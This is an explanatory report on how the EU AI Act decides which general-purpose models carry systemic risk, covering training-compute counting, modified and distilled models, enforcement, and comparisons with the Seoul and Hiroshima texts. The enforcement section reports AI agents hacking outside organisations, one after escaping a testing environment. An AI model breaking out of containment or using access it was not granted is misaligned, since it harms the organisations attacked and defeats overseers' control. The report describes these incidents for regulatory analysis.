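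Those two developments could justify opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more developers pass the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has mentioned adding further thresholds as well as adjusting the present one, and Article 51 also allows it to add benchmarks. Under Recital 111, any such measure should be a strong predictor of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

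The Commission has not changed the figure so far. Its official online copy of Article 51 still gave 10^25 in late November 2026. The Commission can also amend the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, including the threshold of 10,000 business users, which was unchanged in the July 2026 text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The enforcement powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 also let it demand documents and order providers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Omnibus delayed some of the Act's other rules, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while legislators were still negotiating, noted that the proposal did not directly affect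 these powers.

The AI Office used the mildest of its powers first, sending requests on 24 August that asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests without naming the companies, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Not every provider received one. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that received no request may therefore still have a model in the systemic-risk tier.

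The AI Office seems to have a working list of providers with systemic-risk models, because it sent them the extra questions that Mätzler described. It must have either decided for itself which recipients had such models or accepted what the providers had told it.

The names of two recipients became public in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In one incident, in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. In the other, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent its requests after it found that the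 documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because the OpenAI agent had escaped from a testing environment and the Act largely excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Their disagreement is about when coverage begins and does not cast doubt on whether the companies' leading commercial models belong in the upper tier.

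The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, argued that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it does, it will have little time to look for models below the threshold that might deserve designation, and the upper tier will consist mainly of models that their providers reported.

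### The list that Article 52 requires

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date. No official list appears to be public. The Commission's page for the article had no link to one in late October 2026, and the Commission did not mention one when it announced in August that enforcement had begun.

No designation or successful rebuttal has become public. There have probably been no designations, since a designated model should appear on the list. But a provider could have successfully rebutted the classification without the public knowing, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce that it has accepted a provider's arguments.

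Providers have the same duties even without a published list. A model enters the upper tier as soon as it meets the capability condition, whether or not the Commission has published its name, and a designation takes effect through notice to the provider. The missing list disadvantages people who want to know a model's status but have no right to ask, such as journalists, researchers and business customers.

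The Act entitles companies that build on a model to documentation from its provider, but that documentation need not state whether the model is in the upper tier. Under the minimum contents in Annex XII, it has to include the number of parameters, but not the training compute or the number of data points the model was trained on. The provider has to include those two figures in the technical file it keeps for the AI Office. A company building on the model therefore cannot count on having what it needs to work out the training compute itself.

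Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as estimates of a model's training compute or public statements from the provider. Signatures on the EU's Code of Practice are also limited evidence. Soares reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it, while X had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models, so X presumably expected to have one. Meta did not sign any of the code, but this doesn't indicate whether its models carry systemic risk, because the Act applies to them regardless.

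Confidentiality could explain why a future list omits some models. Article 52 protects trade secrets, and because providers have to notify the Commission so early, it may know of models before their developers announce them. But naming a model that anyone in the EU can already buy would probably not reveal a secret.

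## How training compute is counted for new and modified models

Whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends partly on which operations its developer counts. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes computation meant to make a model more capable before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to specialise a model or improve its behaviour. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines provides much of the detail that the Act leaves out.

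### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This always includes the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The Commission also gave examples of compute that developers can leave out, and it may change them as the technology develops.

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
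| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Testing the model, including attacks to find weaknesses | No |
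| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. But if the data is publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate it, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This gives developers an incentive to publish data sets, because doing so can lower a model's official training compute.

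*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended excluding more than the Commission did. It would have left out the generation of any synthetic data, public or private, that developers could reuse for other models, which it compared to preparing an ordinary data set. But the study acknowledged that the recital names synthetic data generation, which probably left the Commission little choice.

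The Commission's general rule covers reinforcement learning, although the Commission did not list it by name. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a person or program grades the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count both, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data also suggests that both should be counted.

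The Commission counts a model's training compute differently for two tests. For the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a broader cumulative total that includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a model that relies heavily on such data could have a much larger total for this test.

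### Estimating from hardware or from architecture

Developers can estimate training compute from the chips they used:

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the developer actually achieved. The Commission used this method for one of the unnamed models behind its 10^23 figure, an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. It assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation:

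(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Utilisation is the hardest of these for outsiders to know. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend some time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Peak speed also depends on the number format. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

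The other method calculates compute from the model's architecture. For many language models, this gives the approximation used earlier for Evo 2, C ≈ 6 × P × D, or six operations per parameter per training token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

The Commission's guidelines define P in this formula as the total number of parameters, but the formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The guidelines have no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, those used for a given token. This is surely right, since the Commission's underlying method is to count the operations performed, and an inactive parameter involves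 almost none.

Developers can use either method, or another one, provided they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, the true total could be above 10^25, and the guidelines contain no special rule for these cases.

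The choice of method can matter as much as the margin. In a comparison of 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that hardware and architecture estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If one method gave 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gave 1.2 × 10^25, only the second would put the model above the threshold. They recommended that the Commission require both estimates and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, but a developer with two such different results would find it hard to defend reporting only the lower one.

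### Three open-weight models

Few leading developers publish enough information for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Meta did so for two models released in 2024. Other models have since overtaken these two, but they are still useful for showing the arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

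6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Whether DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the EU's threshold depends on whether its active or total parameters are counted. The estimate based on active parameters is about a third of the threshold, while using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

The estimate covers pre-training only. DeepSeek later used the same base model to build R1, which reasons at length before answering. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of R1's compute went on training after pre-training. If V3's pre-training made up the other 80%, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

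Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all of its 405 billion parameters count. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues also did a more detailed calculation, which included the extra work of processing long texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25. The two results differ by only about 6%, and both are far above the threshold.

The hardware figures are consistent with a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that training runs for leading models usually last.

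Meta released the model before 2 August 2025, so the transition period Mayer Brown describes gives the company until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for that model.

A more recent example is GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in February 2026. The model has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold, but the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and any private synthetic data. If those made up a fifth of the total, as later training did for R1, it would be about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close enough to the threshold for the 30% margin to matter.

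| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No, before later training |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model, often a small one, to imitate a more capable "teacher" model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total, even if the same company made both. But if the teacher generates non-public training data for the student, the compute used to generate that data does count.

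Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer keeps the best tenth, adds 9 trillion tokens from elsewhere, and trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on the resulting 10 trillion. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the teacher's parameters do not change.

- Generating the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP
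- Training the student: 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student model's total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Most of that compute was used to generate synthetic data with the teacher model. If the developer made the synthetic data public, it could exclude the compute used to generate it and report only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's own training might have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't count toward the student's total in either case.

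Leaving out the teacher's training makes practical sense because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably work out how much of the teacher's compute contributes to the student's abilities. But a student could then inherit much of the ability of a teacher trained with a lot of compute while having a low official total.

The rules are less clear when a provider distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On that reading, a small model distilled from a systemic-risk model might also count as a systemic-risk model. But the exclusion of the teacher's training compute suggests that the student's compute is counted separately. The Commission has not explained how the two rules fit together,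 which matters to providers that sell one model in several sizes.

An outside company that trains a student model from scratch has presumably made a new model, since it hasn't altered the teacher model. If the company instead starts from someone else's open-weight model, it is modifying that model, and a different rule applies.

### The one-third rule for modifications

Many companies adapt existing models rather than train their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said companies making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

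The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

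The criterion is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a million extra documents, for example, takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. Under a fixed limit, training on the same data could have made someone the provider of a large model but not of a small one.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. To use that much compute, a company that updated all of the model's parameters would need to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of the original number. Many modifiers freeze most of the parameters and train only a small part. This takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so they would need about 7.8 trillion tokens.

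Actual modifications usually take far less compute than this. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, built Tülu 405B from Meta's model. In one stage of training, the institute showed the model pairs of good and bad answers to teach it to prefer the good ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the amount needed to make the institute a provider under the criterion. The institute did other training too, but supervised fine-tuning on examples also takes relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that, for Meta's own version of Llama, it took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

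A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount:

| Original model | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | One third of the original training compute |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
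| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The substitutes, a third of 10^25 FLOP and a third of 10^23 FLOP, are usually stricter than the real limit. If Meta had kept its figures secret, a modifier of Llama would have become a provider with about a quarter as much compute. The difference can be much larger in the lower tier, where a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP has a real limit of 2 × 10^24, 60 times the substitute. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to estimate the original compute if they can. They also need to know whether the original model carries systemic risk, which is hard to find out without a public list of such models.

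Once a modifier becomes a provider, its duties depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier takes on the duties of a systemic-risk model provider, including notifying the Commission.

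Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while keeping the parameters on their own servers, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides case by case whether it was the customer or the original provider, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. A customer that never holds the parameters therefore has a good argument that the provider made the change.

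### Training that pushes a model over the threshold

A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, because the model is below the 10^25 threshold. If further training takes the model past 10^25, the result depends on who does that training.

| Who does the further training | Extra compute | New total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
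| The original developer | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The same model enters the upper tier, and the developer must notify the Commission |
| Another company | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (44%) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | The other company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Another company | 2 × 10^24 FLOP (22%) | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The other company does not meet the one-third criterion, and neither company is clearly responsible |

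The guidelines cover modifications to models that already carry systemic risk, but they do not directly address a company that takes another developer's model over the threshold. However, the Commission's counting rules include the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds on. A company that adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore also count the original 9 × 10^24, which puts its model above the threshold.

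If the company adds only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total under the same counting rule is above 10^25, but the company is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The original developer still has a version at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and had no part in the later training. A model can therefore pass the threshold without anyone having a clear duty to report it.

This gap exists only when the original model was trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Below that level, any modification large enough to take the total past 10^25 also uses more than a third of the original compute, so the modifier becomes a provider. The Commission could close the gap in a particular case by finding a smaller modification significant, since the one-third threshold is only indicative. It might also try to designate the modified model, but it would still have to decide who the provider was.

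### Many small changes and merged models

The one-third criterion applies to "the modification", in the singular. If three companies modify an open-weight model in turn, each adding compute equal to 30% of the original amount, the final model has had 90% more training compute than the original, but no company has exceeded one third. The guidelines do not specify whether the last company should compare its work with the original model or with the version it received, though it is below the limit either way. They also do not specify whether one company must add up several rounds of its own changes, but the Commission would be unlikely to accept a company splitting a single project into stages to avoid the rule.

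A single small change can also have a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of the original training compute. The model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68%. This result covers one skill in one small model, so it doesn't prove that small changes can transform a model generally. But it suggests that a third of the original compute is a poor guide to when a particular ability will change.

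Sun and colleagues argue that the status of some modified models is uncertain because "model" lacks a clear definition. They describe a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by kind instead of by compute. It would treat new standing instructions, access to a document store and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Substantial changes would include reinforcement learning from feedback and "jailbreaking" (getting around a model's safeguards). Removing safeguards can take very little compute, so this approach would catch some dangerous changes that the one-third criterion misses. However, someone would still have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor.

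Another option is to measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified versions, or using indirect measures such as compute and data. Direct comparison is closer to the Commission's underlying test, which is whether the model has changed significantly. But it requires testing, whereas a small company can usually work out its compute from a bill for rented chips.

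A developer can merge two finished models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total includes the compute used to train both original models. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a merged model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, even if it were barely better than either of them.

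If both models came from the same base, adding their totals would count the base twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting shared training once, and the Commission presumably would too, since the developer performed those operations only once. When a developer combines finished models into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, an exception the Commission did not make. Under their rule, ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

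It is also unclear whether someone who merges two companies' open-weight models becomes a provider. If only averaging the weights counts as the modification, the compute used is close to zero, but if the second model's training also counts, it could easily exceed a third of the first model's training compute. The guidelines support the broader count when calculating the merged model's total compute, but they do not apply it to deciding who the provider is.

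### Compute at run time

A model also uses compute when it answers a question, and many models do better when they can reason for longer or try several answers and choose the best. This run-time compute does not count toward the EU's threshold, because it does not train the model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold with a US executive order that has since been revoked and with the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. None of the three attached a duty to run-time compute.

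Erben and colleagues would leave run-time compute out of a threshold aimed at developers, because it often depends on choices made by customers, whom the developer does not control. But they would count the same techniques when developers use them during training. For example, the compute a model uses in an hour of work on a customer's problem would not count unless the developer privately saved the answer and trained the model on it.

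### Figures that nobody else can check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the threshold rules in the three jurisdictions it examined all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None of the jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

Developers may also lack the information they need to count compute. A company that buys synthetic text from another firm's model through an API usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't calculate the compute behind each token. Erben and colleagues mention a data set that researchers built with 17 models, many of them from developers that had not disclosed their compute. That data set is public, so nobody has to count the compute used to make it, but the developer of a private one made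 in the same way would have to guess part of its total.

Erben and colleagues suggest ways to check the compute that providers report. The Commission could compare a provider's hardware and architecture estimates, or investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer had used. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments or the companies' consent. Unusually good performance alone could not prove that a provider had underreported, because the developer might just be more efficient.

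### Hiroshima and Seoul

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments have no rules for counting compute, because neither uses a compute threshold. They also have no rule for deciding when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. Under the Hiroshima Code, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to judge for itself whether it is developing an advanced AI system.

If a Seoul signatory made a very small change to another developer's frontier model, the result could count as the signatory's own frontier model and be covered by the commitments. In the EU, the same change would almost certainly use far less than a third of the original training compute, so the original developer would remain the only provider.

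## Scope by comparison with the most advanced models

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments have no compute threshold, so whether they cover a model depends on how it compares with other models. The EU AI Act's legal test is a similar comparison, with training compute as a shortcut.

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act and the Seoul definition, in AGORA's copy, both depend on whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Their wording differs in two small ways that could matter.

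The EU refers to capabilities "recorded" in the leading models, which suggests that somebody has observed or measured them. The Seoul text refers to capabilities "present" in those models, which only have to exist, so it also covers abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Developers don't always know everything a model can do when they release it, and according to Recital 111, on the European Commission's site, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

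The two texts also use different comparison groups. The EU compares a model with other general-purpose AI models, a category that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Seoul text refers only to "models". If a company had an unreleased model far ahead of anything on the market, the Commission could arguably ignore it when deciding what "most advanced" means. Read literally, the Seoul text would require a signatory to take it into account, although in practice only the company that built the model would know about it.

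The larger difference is who decides whether a model matches the most advanced ones. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to persuade the Commission that the model does not. A Seoul signatory decides for itself. Signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders help assess risks, the adequacy of the company's safety framework and whether the company follows it, but they did not promise to let anyone check which of their models count as frontier AI.

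The Hiroshima Code defines its scope by comparison only with the words "most advanced". *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) mentions the Code and the Seoul commitments side by side, with "advanced AI systems" in the Code's title and "frontier AI" for the commitments, but does not explain whether the two terms cover the same technology.

### What "most advanced" could mean

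On the strictest reading, the comparison is with the single best model available. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. On this reading, most leading models would leave scope within a few months of entering it.

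The strict reading also assumes that one model is best at everything. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI, it scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If a model had to match the best in every field, even the overall leader would have failed. Both definitions also refer to the most advanced "models", in the plural, which suggests a group rather than a single winner.

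A looser reading includes any model within some margin of the best. This fits the plural better and allows for measurement error, but neither text specifies the margin.

The text could instead cover any model at least as good as the best one available when the governments or companies agreed on the wording. Epoch AI's scores show that this bar is now low.

| Text | Date | Best model at the time | ECI score |
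|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | 30 October 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| EU AI Act, entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |

Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 130.8 in March 2025, enough to pass all three. Every 2026 release in Epoch AI's data from 1 September scored at least 142. A fixed date would therefore cover almost every new general-purpose model that is benchmarked, which can't be what the drafters meant by "most advanced". For the EU, the Commission has rejected this reading and compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification.

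That leaves the reading with a margin as the most workable one for all three texts.

### Margins on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring how far a model is from the most advanced ones requires a scale, and the EU has at least considered one. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested using principal components analysis, a statistical method, to condense models' results on existing benchmarks into a few measures, which the Commission could then use to pick out models with high-impact capabilities. The study is part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not bind the Commission.

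The ECI does a similar job and has published scores for many models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a record score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a margin in points converts to time as follows:

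months = (margin ÷ 14) × 12

| Margin below 174 | Time at 14 points a year | Lowest score covered | Models from the leading developers | Open-weight and smaller developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 169 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra | None known |
| 10 points | 8.6 months | 164 | Also Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon | Perhaps Kimi K3.1 Pro |
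| 15 points | 12.9 months | 159 | Also Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | Perhaps Amazon Ergo as well |

GPT-6.2 Astra is in the top row because *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described it and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index. Opus 5.5 might belong there too. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied at 166.

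In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, only four models scored 159 or more, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The best model known to be open-weight was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 157.3. DeepSeek's best model scored 155.2, and Mistral's most recent model in the data, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 142.5. The August models from xAI and Meta, both large developers, scored 156.2 and 155.2, so a scope limited to models within 15 points of today's leader would exclude them too.

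Newer open-weight models have come closer, but their position has to be inferred from another index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to find the first public proprietary model that matched or beat each open-weight model's score. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, this was Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that level 93 days before 3 December. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, it was Claude Fable 5, 177 days before that date.

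If the two indices ranked these models alike, Kimi K3.1 Pro would score at most about 166 on the ECI and Ergo at most about 162, so the table lists them as possible. But the indices don't always agree. Raschka put the earlier Kimi K3, at release, 95 days behind, but it came out 133 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to reach its score on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be further behind on the ECI than Raschka's figures suggest, and a score only a couple of points lower would put it outside the 10-point margin.

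Converting points into months also depends on steady progress, and recent progress has been uneven. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line. At the trend rate, a 15-point gain takes almost 13 months, but OpenAI released the first model to score above 159, GPT-5.5 Pro, only six and a half months before Fable 5.2. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so the same gain would have taken two and a half years. Anyone choosing a margin has to decide whether to fix it in points or in months, because a given number of points represents less time when progress speeds up.

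### Leaving scope without changing

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the index, 162.5, when Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. A rule covering models within 5 points of the leading score would have stopped covering it when GPT-6 Astra scored 169. A 10-point margin would have covered it until 9 November, five months after its release, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 raised the leading score above 172.5. A 15-point margin would cover it until the leading score passed 177.5, about three months after 9 November at the trend rate.

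Kimi K3 would have been in scope for an even shorter time. At its release on 16 July, it was 5.2 points behind the leader, inside a 10-point margin. Less than four months later, Fable 5.2 left it 16.7 points behind, outside even a 15-point margin. The gap widened because other companies released better models, not because Moonshot changed Kimi K3 or restricted its use.

Measurement error can have the same effect. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so its true score might be within 15 points of 174. Epoch AI also revises its scores. It first gave GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Lee, but had raised the score to 169 by November. A 5-point margin below Fable 5.2 would exclude GPT-6 Astra at the earlier score but include it at the later one.

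Epoch AI has since adopted a statistical method better suited to comparing two models directly, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Using it, Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A company or regulator could base a test on such figures, for instance by treating a model as matching the leader unless it is at least 95% likely to be worse. Under that test, Opus 5.5 would have matched GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5.1 would not have, despite being only about 3 points behind.

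### How signatories define the models they cover

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework, in which it must specify which models it will test. The examples below are from 2024 and 2025. Companies often revise their frameworks, so the current rules may differ.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 took a similar approach to the Seoul Commitments. Microsoft planned to test its most advanced models on benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. It would then examine any model that showed frontier capabilities more closely for dangerous capabilities.

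Anthropic compared new models with its own earlier ones instead. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last model that had been fully assessed. Anthropic took "notably more capable" to mean a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

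OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 applied to every frontier model that the company planned to release, and gave o1 and o3 as examples. It also applied to agents that substantially advanced the capability frontier, including some used only inside the company, and to minor updates that turned out to be unexpectedly capable.

Magic is a small American company that builds coding models. In its *AGI Readiness Policy* of July 2024, it committed to begin full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models exceeded a fixed threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems.

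The same model can be in scope under one of these approaches and out of scope under another. Suppose a developer that is 12 points behind the leader on the ECI releases a model 8 points better than its last one. Microsoft's approach might exclude the model, because others are well ahead. Anthropic's would probably include it, because it is a large improvement on the developer's previous model. Under Magic's approach, the result would depend only on the model's programming score, so a better model from another company could not take it out of scope.

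Anthropic's and Magic's rules are easier for each company to apply because they require no information about other developers' models. They also differ slightly in purpose from the Seoul definition, because they determine when a developer's own models have changed enough to need new tests. A signatory can test more models than it promised to, but if its definition is narrower than the one in the Seoul text, it could miss a model that the commitments cover.

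### The case for and against relative definitions

The best argument for a relative definition is that nobody has to keep amending it. A fixed threshold set in May 2024 at GPT-4o's level of capability would have covered small open-weight models within a year. The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness, so legislators gave the Commission the power to change it. A threshold defined by comparison with the most advanced models rises as those models improve, which keeps the commitments focused on the few developers whose models can do things no earlier model could.

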